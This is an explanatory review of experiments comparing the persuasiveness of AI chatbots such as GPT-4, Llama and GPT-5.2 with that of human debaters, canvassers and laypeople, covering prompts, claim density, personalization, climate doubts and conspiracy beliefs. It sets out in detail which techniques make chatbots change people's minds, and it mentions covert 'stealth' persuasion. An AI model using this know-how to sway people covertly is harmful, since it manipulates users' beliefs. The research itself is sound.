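In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. They randomly assigned each person one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

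Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not differ detectably from human opponents. With it, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans (95% interval 26% to 161%). If we compare one debate of each kind and leave out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.81 / 2.81).

The original article concluded that the personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information could be due to chance (P = 0.07), but the finding that GPT-4 with the information was more persuasive than human debaters still stands.

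The debate format makes these results hard to apply to ordinary conversation. Participants had to defend their assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, they tended to end up closer to that side than they started. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more. A chatbot free to write at length might have outperformed the human debaters by more.

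*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) pitted Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each of 100 debates without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters thought it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing or original. Llama 3.1 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and the raters judged who had debated better, not whose opponent had changed their mind.

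### Replies on a Reddit forum

OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and later models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The models wrote replies to existing posts. Human evaluators then read each post with one reply, from either a model or a Reddit user, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A model's score is the probability that a random reply from it gets a higher rating than a random human reply, so a score of 50% means the model does as well as the humans.

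In the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a report on the safety tests of a new model, GPT-3.5 scored 50%, GPT-4o 78% and o1-preview 82%. Ars Technica's article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* puts GPT-3.5 at 38% instead. In the December 2024 version of the card, GPT-4o and the o1 models all scored roughly 80 to 90%, partly because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range for o3-mini. All of these models scored well above GPT-3.5, but none passed 95%, the level that OpenAI would consider clearly superhuman.

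These scores probably exaggerate how much persuasion improved. The evaluators judged whether a reply seemed persuasive, but nobody measured whether it changed the original poster's opinion. As Bai and colleagues note, a message can make a better impression without changing more minds. The 2024 experiment with 24 models did measure attitudes, and it found that the models were not significantly more persuasive than human writers.

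Ratings can also depend on a message's argument. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers found GPT-4's messages about the HPV vaccine more persuasive than human ones when the messages addressed fears of side effects or appealed to what others do. They preferred the human messages about how convenient vaccination is. This study, too, measured perceived persuasiveness, so we can't tell from it which messages would lead more people to support vaccination.

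### Frontier models against experts

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 paper that tested recent models on British participants. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each person to rate a policy stance from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, GPT-4o. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human. The conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns, and participants then rated the stance again.

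The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to champion debaters. The researchers selected the best crowd workers through a four-round tournament, keeping roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for all the persuaders, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

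| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (pp, 0 to 100 scale) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
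| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain any of them. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. Debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople, so an experiment that compares a chatbot only with crowd workers will make it look much further ahead of humans than one that recruits experts.

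Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them used a coaching tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The tool also showed how far each of those conversations had shifted the other person's views. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

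AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points after the coaching. (The 6.0 uses only AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.) The lead narrowed by more than the debaters improved, so some of the change probably reflects differences between the two experiments. The gap closed only when the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human.

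No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI either. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, about 4 pp below the AI average. These estimates are rough because most people held only 8 to 25 conversations, and the statistical model pulls each person's result towards their group's average to reduce noise. Even without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, whereas chance would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. An exceptional human persuader may exist, but there is no sign of one among these 275 people.

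The AI also led on all 10 issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points, and in a fourth experiment it raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

All of these conversations took place by text between strangers, which may favour AI. Canvassers and debaters normally speak aloud. The software stopped everyone from pasting in text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't prepare answers in advance. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any stranger, because the listener already trusts them. The listeners were paid volunteers, and many of them took part several times.

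### Who changed their minds?

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Drift between surveys should affect both groups about equally, so the AI's advantage of 16.5 percentage points on this yes/no measure is good evidence that it was better than humans at winning over opponents.

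On the 0 to 100 scale, AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who were less favourable at the start. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. Similarly, the opinion minority moved more in the GPT-3 conversation study. In both studies, people with low initial scores had more room to move, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result.

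Less favourable people have more room to move, which might explain the whole difference in AI's lead. Suppose persuasion closes a fixed share of the distance between someone's starting point and 100. If the 25th percentile were 30 and the 75th were 70, the less favourable person would have 70 points of room and the more favourable one would have 30. Every effect, including AI's lead, would then be 70 / 30 = 2.3 times as large for the less favourable person. These starting points are invented, but the actual leads differ by a similar factor, 8.7 / 3.7 = 2.4. So opponents may be no more open to argument than anyone else.

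Evidence on GPT-3-era models points the other way. In the smoking and assault weapons experiments, Bai and colleagues found that the AI messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. Every 10 extra points of initial support added about 0.5 pp to the effect, so someone starting at 80 would have moved about 3 pp more than someone starting at 20. The human messages showed no such pattern. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a message can't respond to an opponent's objections as a chatbot can. But their experiments had a control group, which the GPT-3 conversation study lacked, so their result is a reason to doubt that GPT-3 was especially good at persuading opponents.

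Which side people start on may also matter. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the four models had effects of 17 to 26 percentage points on the yes/no measure among people who initially opposed the minimum wage increase or the immigrant tuition policy, but 8 to 12 points among supporters. Every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so initial disagreement can't account for the difference. The models may have argued the liberal side better, or the conservatives in this online sample may have held their views less firmly.

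### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns rarely hold long conversations with voters, so advertisements are a more realistic benchmark for many political uses. In their August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the immigrant tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points on the yes/no measure, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

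The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used the result of an earlier experiment, in which an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. They gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure.

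The chatbots had far more time to make their case, writing 614 words in a typical conversation, whereas a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 spoken words. The experiment shows that a conversation can persuade more than an advertisement, but a human given several minutes to reply to objections might also beat the advertisement. A campaign would also have to consider reach, since it is much easier to show voters a short video than to get them to talk with a chatbot.

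### How far ahead of GPT-3?

The human yardstick now gives a second estimate of the progress since GPT-3, besides the one based on training compute. On smoking, GPT-3's messages were 0.3 pp more persuasive than those of lay writers. In the 2026 experiments, AI was 8.2 pp more persuasive than random laypeople. If the lay persuaders were equally good in both cases, the newer models' advantage over GPT-3 is

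8.2 − 0.3 = 7.9 pp

on the 0 to 100 scale. Combining the sampling errors of the two results gives a range of about 5.5 to 10.3 pp. The compute-based estimate was lower, at 4.5 pp, but it was for GPT-4.5, which came out before most of the models in the 2026 experiments.

This range understates the uncertainty, mainly because the GPT-3 result comes from static messages. The lay writers could polish their text before submitting it, whereas the people in the 2026 experiments had to type replies live. If that made them less persuasive relative to a machine, 7.9 pp is too high. But conversation would have been harder for GPT-3 too, because it had to follow an argument over several turns, and its replies in the conversation study often had little substance. The figure is too low if GPT-3 would have done worse than laypeople in conversation.

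Another difference is that the GPT-3 result comes from Americans and a single policy, while the 2026 result comes from British participants and 10 issues that debaters had picked. Even so, a lead of several points over GPT-3 seems likely.

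## Does a chatbot persuade by its manner or by its information?

Newer chatbots are better than GPT-3 at staying on topic, sounding warm and attentive, tailoring a case to the person, and supplying relevant facts within seconds. Any of these improvements might explain why they change more minds.

Coherence (staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side) accounted for the advantage of larger models in the 2024 experiment with 24 models, but the leading models already had perfect coherence scores. Coherence probably explains part of the progress since GPT-3, which sometimes missed the point it was supposed to argue. It can't explain why some of today's leading chatbots persuade more than others, or why they beat champion debaters.

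### Warmth and listening

In the GPT-3 conversation study, the people who enjoyed the chat least moved furthest towards support. Regression to the mean may explain part of that shift, but the result suggests that a conversation can persuade people without being pleasant. Experiments that vary a chatbot's manner are better evidence.

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments in which they asked 1,035 Americans for their views on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit and energy policy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

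Both versions made people's views less extreme than the control conversation did, by 0.28 standard deviations (SD) for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 SD for the listening one. The two did not differ significantly from each other, but the margin of error allows for a difference of up to 0.20 SD, which would be large compared with a total effect of 0.27 SD.

The chatbot's manner did affect how people felt. Those who talked with the listening chatbot felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than those who talked with the blunt one, by 0.55 SD on one measure. They were also 1.35 SD more willing to talk with the chatbot again. Listening might therefore increase persuasion over time if people return for more conversations, even if it adds little to a single one.

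Superficial friendliness may reduce persuasion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to judge a budget for flood barriers in an imaginary city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with a chatbot that argued against it. The chatbot used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but with some participants it also praised their questions and added emojis. This warmer version lowered confidence in the recommendation by 7.2 points less than the neutral version did.

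Compliments and emojis are a limited form of warmth. The effect was also no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. But with every version of the chatbot, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The experiment had no control conversation, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

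People's impressions of a chatbot are also a poor guide to its influence. *The Decision to Verify* reports that people in an experiment trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about charitable giving with one of eight chatbots with different personalities. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to donate more. That tendency is weak evidence, since only about 45 people talked with each chatbot, and personality had no detectable effect on donations overall. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated a chatbot that shifted their moral judgments as no more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot that did not.

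Seeming human doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the chatbot as an AI or a human expert, and whether it used a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced belief in every condition, and the size of the reduction did not differ significantly between conditions.

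### Facts and other techniques

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for prompting the chatbot in the *Levers* experiments. In one, the information prompt, they asked it for facts and evidence. In another, the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Other strategies, including storytelling and describing what others believe, drew on research about how people persuade each other.

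The information prompt worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 attitude scale, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 pp.

Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt. *Moral reframing* ties a position to the listener's core values, for example by presenting climate policy to a conservative as a matter of national strength. *Deep canvassing* draws out the other person's views at length before offering any arguments. Canvassers have changed attitudes through long personal conversations at people's doors, but the chatbots had at most ten turns, and each turn they spent listening left fewer for arguing.

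To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether true or false. GPT-4o counted the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The information prompt produced the most claims, and across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

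The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Choosing replies with a reward model made the open models 2.32 pp more persuasive, but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims account for only

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 pp,

or about 15% of the gain. The reward model may have picked more relevant claims, or replies that were better in some other way.

Election experiments also suggest that chatbots persuade by their information. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, examined the strategies chatbots used in three countries and concluded that they persuaded with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding that aim.

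*Just the Facts* tested several explanations on conspiracy beliefs by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. In some, the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds or asked them to debate it. In others, the AI kept its answers concise or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell in all of these versions, but it did not fall when the researchers told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

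This is strong evidence that facts matter in changing minds about conspiracy theories, which usually rest on factual claims that evidence can rebut. A disagreement over immigration may depend more on values. Banning facts may also make a chatbot worse in other ways, an objection that Chen, Kalla and Le raise about a similar test by Lin and colleagues. The chatbot may become vague or evasive, and less persuasive for that reason.

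### Slowing the AI down

The 2026 study of expert persuaders tested the role of information in another way, by limiting how much of it a chatbot could deliver, without telling it to avoid facts. In the study's first experiment, elite debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI had written 294 words in under a second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some listeners to an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because some models kept overshooting the requested number of words and others undershot it. The researchers therefore changed the request every day so that the overall average would come out right. If *E* is the average they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected,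 the next target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, suppose the goal is 51 words per message, but the average after 40% of the conversations is 60. The remaining messages must then average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words per message.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay (seconds) | Turns | Persuasive effect relative to unconstrained AI (pp, 0 to 100 scale) |
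|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | −4.1 |

The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of turns hardly changed, so people leaving earlier doesn't explain the lost lead.

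The constraint experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation between claims and persuasion, which could arise even if the number of claims had no effect. A better model may both know more facts and choose better arguments, so it would make more claims and persuade more people. An interested listener might also ask more questions, which would draw out more claims, and be easier to persuade. In the experiment, the same models had the same instruction to persuade with facts, and some listeners were randomly assigned the brief, slow version. The constraint must therefore have caused the 4.2 pp drop, apart from sampling error.

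The missing claims may not have caused the whole difference, because message length, reply speed and the number of claims changed together. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply may have bored people, and it may also have given them more time to think of counterarguments. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing an AI that writes long messages slowly, one that writes short messages quickly, and one that writes long messages with few facts.

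Listeners' ratings somewhat support the view that a chatbot persuades by its information. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 0 to 100 scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell less, by 6 to 7 points. However, changing their minds may have led people to rate the arguments more highly, so we can't tell from the ratings which came first.

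The debaters' results are harder to explain by counting claims. Coaching raised their number of claims by 54%, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3.0 to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims in messages of similar length, yet it was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept a lead. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or made up for having fewer with something else, such as rapport.

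The researchers' statistical comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. With the constrained AI included, human persuaders were 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI when both made the same number of claims, though this difference could be due to chance.

Softer techniques alone don't seem to explain how the human persuaders did so well with few claims. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

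A more confident tone doesn't explain the unconstrained AI's lead over humans either. It used fewer words that stress certainty than the human persuaders did, although it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

Even if claims cause persuasion, each additional one probably adds less. The constraint removed about 25 claims and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, or 0.17 points per claim. The figure was 0.30 points per claim in the *Levers* experiments, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

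### When asking for facts backfires

The main contrary evidence comes from the two experiments by Chen and colleagues on the minimum wage and immigrant tuition. They used the same information prompt as the *Levers* experiments but found no overall gain over a plain request to persuade. The table shows how much the information prompt changed each model's persuasive effect on the yes/no measure.

| Company | August 2025 (pp) | November 2025 (pp) |
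|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Google (Gemini) | +1.8 | −2.3 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | −4.4 | −9.4 |
| xAI (Grok) | +0.8 | +3.3 |

The drop for OpenAI's models is the clearest result because it appeared in both experiments. The gain for Claude is much less certain. In August, each difference had a standard error of about 1.6 pp, so a gain of 0.7 pp could easily be luck. Excluding OpenAI's models, the prompt added an average of 1.1 pp in August and 1.3 pp in November. The results therefore differ from those of the *Levers* experiments largely because of GPT, which is puzzling because the information prompt had worked especially well for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

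The choice of issues may be part of the reason. Many issues in the *Levers* experiments were probably unfamiliar enough that the facts were new to participants, whereas Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years. But if Claude's gain on those two issues is real, it suggests that the facts could still help when a different model presented them.

Chen and colleagues also looked for techniques associated with larger changes of mind. They used GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, to propose techniques from samples of the conversations, and then GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten of them. Each extra point for calls to action, such as suggesting that the listener phone a state representative, was associated with an additional shift of 0.38 points on the five-point attitude scale. The figure for named sources, evidence and numbers was 0.007, which is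 indistinguishable from zero. Hedging and directly challenging the listener were associated with smaller shifts.

GPT-5 used calls to action unusually often when it had the plain request, so the information prompt may have replaced an effective technique. However, nobody assigned these techniques at random. A chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the listener has started to agree, and more likely to challenge someone who is resisting. Calls to action could therefore be mostly a result of successful persuasion, and challenges a result of failed persuasion. The rating for sources and numbers also differs from claim density, because a chatbot can make many factual claims without naming a source or giving a figure.

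In a later British study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the information prompt raised support for a petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts. But it was the least effective of the eight strategies they compared for getting people to sign. Facts therefore seem to be a good default for changing opinions, but the size of the benefit depends on the model, the issue and the outcome.

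### What conversation adds

Part of a chatbot's advantage may come from being able to reply. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages. These figures imply that static messages moved attitudes by about 7 pp on the attitude scale, and conversations by between 10 and 11 pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation persuades more than a short static message, an advantage they note smaller studies had not found. Their comparison doesn't show that the exchange itself is the reason, because a conversation of seven turns usually contains far more words than the static message, and probably more facts. A fairer test would give some people a static text as long and as full of facts as the conversation.

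According to Genç and colleagues, one study that comes closer to isolating the effect of format found that a chatbot's messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination were more convincing than a web page displaying the same arguments. This suggests that a chatbot can add something beyond the information, although a message that people find convincing doesn't necessarily change their minds.

### Knowing who the listener is

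Researchers can also give a chatbot facts about the listener so that it can tailor its case, which is called *personalization*. In the *Levers* experiments, some chatbots received the person's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it. Later versions also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, either to train the chatbot or to choose its replies. On average, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points on the attitude scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

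Other studies disagree about whether personalization helps. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. Readers found the matched messages more persuasive and were more willing to pay or donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a chatbot's wrong guess about its listener may reduce persuasion more than a right guess would have increased it.

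In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, personalization lowered the chatbot's persuasive effect by 7.1 points compared with the neutral version. The personalized chatbot said it would explain its points using the person's job, studies or hobbies, then offered analogies from them. When it also used compliments and emojis, the loss was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The arguments stayed the same, so the analogies made the answers longer without adding anything about the budget. They may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious.

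A missing comparison group can make personalization look more effective than it is. Yazan and colleagues note that chatbots in three of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues personalized their answers for everyone, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people who received no personalized answers and found no significant difference between them and those who did.

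The kind of information a chatbot has about a person may matter too. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Teeny and Matz, who argue that tailoring a message to a trait works only if the trait matters to the person. A chatbot may therefore gain little from knowing someone's age and education, but more from knowing their moral outlook.

The small average in the *Levers* experiments, 0.43 pp, is only the added effect of knowing more about the person before the conversation. The chatbots without personal data could still read and respond to everything the person typed, so the result does not show that adapting to the listener is useless. GPT-3 could read its users' messages too, so the personal data available to newer chatbots probably accounts for little of their lead over it.

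## How far do newer chatbots move beliefs on scientific questions?

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, they should be persuasive on scientific questions. Experiments on conspiracy theories fit this, since belief fell by a large amount after a single conversation. On climate change, the closest match to the GPT-3 study, chatbots have weakened people's specific doubts but changed their general attitudes only slightly.

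### Doubts about climate change

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change. They report in an earlier version of the paper that 1,947 people named one. The most common reservations were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem feels overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would hurt the economy (8%). Two thirds named something else, so no single standard message could have answered most people's reservations.

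The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group talked with a language model that tried to address each person's reservation, and another had a control conversation. The third had a control conversation and then read a static message about the scientific consensus on climate change.

The tailored conversation substantially reduced how strongly people held their reservation, while the consensus message had no significant effect. This comparison unfairly favours the chatbot, because knowing that scientists agree about global warming does little to help someone who feels overwhelmed by it. Both treatments slightly improved general climate attitudes, which are a fairer test, and the chatbot improved them more, especially willingness to make sacrifices for the climate.

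The chatbot mostly presented facts, but it also tried to evoke positive emotions and motivate people to act. It rarely appealed to people's values or cited sources from their own social or political group. People's beliefs changed less when it did, perhaps because it used these appeals when someone was resisting. The conversations also changed Republicans' beliefs, though less than those of Democrats and independents.

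Hornsey and colleagues found weaker effects in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*. In their first experiment, with 949 people, climate skeptics who talked briefly with ChatGPT became less confident in their skeptical views and more willing to act for the environment. A second experiment, with 333 people, had similar results and also found reduced general climate skepticism and more support for climate policies. All the effects were small, and the effect on general skepticism differed between the experiments.

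The studies probably differ partly because of who took part. Hornsey and colleagues studied skeptics, whereas Czarnek and colleagues accepted anyone with a reservation, including people who presumably accepted the science but felt overwhelmed.

The comparison groups also differed. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, note that Hornsey's controls read a press release about a climate science report, while Czarnek's talked about an unrelated topic. If the press release persuaded some people, it would have made the chatbot's effect look smaller. The choice of model is a less likely explanation because both studies used ChatGPT, though ChatGPT has run on several models.

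The two sets of results also conflict less than they first seem to, because the most striking result from Czarnek and colleagues concerns people's confidence in the particular doubt they had raised, while the most disappointing result from Hornsey and colleagues concerns general attitudes. In both studies, people became less sure of their particular doubt, and their general attitudes moved little or unreliably.

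Hornsey and colleagues also found that extending the conversation from three rounds to six brought no further benefit. The chatbot may have made its best points in the first three rounds. But if three rounds have only a small effect, three more might add only a fraction of that, and a study would need thousands of participants to detect it.

### Headlines and misjudged climate actions

In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon tried to make climate news more appealing to skeptics, who often avoid it. They had Llama 3 rewrite headlines to avoid clashing with the views of someone who denies climate change. A headline about climate change making aircraft turbulence worse became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". Of 58 rewritten headlines, the researchers dropped 11 that didn't improve skeptics' expected reactions,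 and a professional fact-checker rejected another 19 as inaccurate or not relevant enough.

They showed 2,000 Americans either the original or the rewritten headlines in a simulated social media feed. Skeptics were 11 percentage points more likely to upvote a rewritten climate headline and 7 points more likely to bookmark it, although the increase in bookmarks could be due to chance. Skeptics also seemed more likely to regret a bookmark if the headline had been rewritten.

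Each participant then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by an average of 0.8 to 2.7 points on three attitude scales from 0 to 100. Rewriting the headlines affected which articles skeptics chose but had no detectable effect on how much an article persuaded them. Even these small shifts may be overestimates, because nobody answered the questions twice without reading an article, and the researchers reminded participants of their first answers before inviting them to revise them.

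Skeptics may also be less likely to believe a chatbot. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check climate claims. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible.

Even people who worry about climate change often overestimate the effect of actions that cut emissions a little and underestimate the effect of those that cut them a lot, such as living without a car. Remshard and colleagues randomly assigned 1,201 such people to four groups. One group discussed climate actions with a chatbot that was given emissions figures and told to tailor its advice. Another used an ordinary chatbot, a third searched the web, and the fourth did nothing.

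The specially prepared chatbot improved people's ranking of climate actions by 0.23 SD compared with doing nothing, and by 0.20 SD compared with the ordinary chatbot. It did not improve rankings significantly more than a web search, but it increased intentions to take the most effective actions by 0.22 SD more than the search did. The improvement in rankings did not explain this difference. The chatbot may have motivated people in some other way, for example by suggesting actions that suited their circumstances.

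In this experiment, as in the GPT-3 study, participants opened the conversation, which was about learning rather than winning an argument. Support for climate policies did not differ significantly between the groups, but it averaged about 85 points in all of them, so it had little room to rise.

### Conspiracy theories

The largest effects come from experiments on conspiracy theories, many of which concern matters of fact. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The main analysis covered the 2,190 people whose statement described a conspiracy theory and who rated their confidence in it above 50.

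Some participants then had a three-round conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to refute the theory, starting from the evidence they had given. The rest had a control conversation. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among those who discussed their theory and by 1% among controls. After the conversation, 27.4% of the discussion group were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. Belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic, which are closest to the scientific questions here, fell by 11.8 percentage points relative to controls.

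In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the procedure with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. The table compares the persuasive effects.

| Experiment | Model | Reduction in belief (pp, 0 to 100 scale) | Reduction (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 | 0.79 |
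| Costello and colleagues, less attentive participants | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 0.88 |

The result for GPT-5.2 falls between the two main results for GPT-4 Turbo, so the newer model is not clearly better at changing beliefs. The estimates are uncertain by about 2 to 3 points in either direction, and the samples differed, which could hide a modest improvement. It may also be that GPT-4 Turbo could already produce most of the useful counterevidence, since people have written detailed rebuttals of well-known conspiracy theories for years.

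Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a lower average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. The figure comes from the *AI Trials Observatory*, an ongoing review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg.

The effects in the table may be larger partly because of the standard deviation used to calculate them. Only people at or above the midpoint could take part, so their first ratings were close together. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, ratings had an SD of 15.6 before the usual conversation and 24.6 after it, because some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all. The 0.88 SD effect for GPT-5.2 uses the narrower spread from before the conversation. Dividing the same 13.1-point effect by 24.6 would give 0.53 SD.

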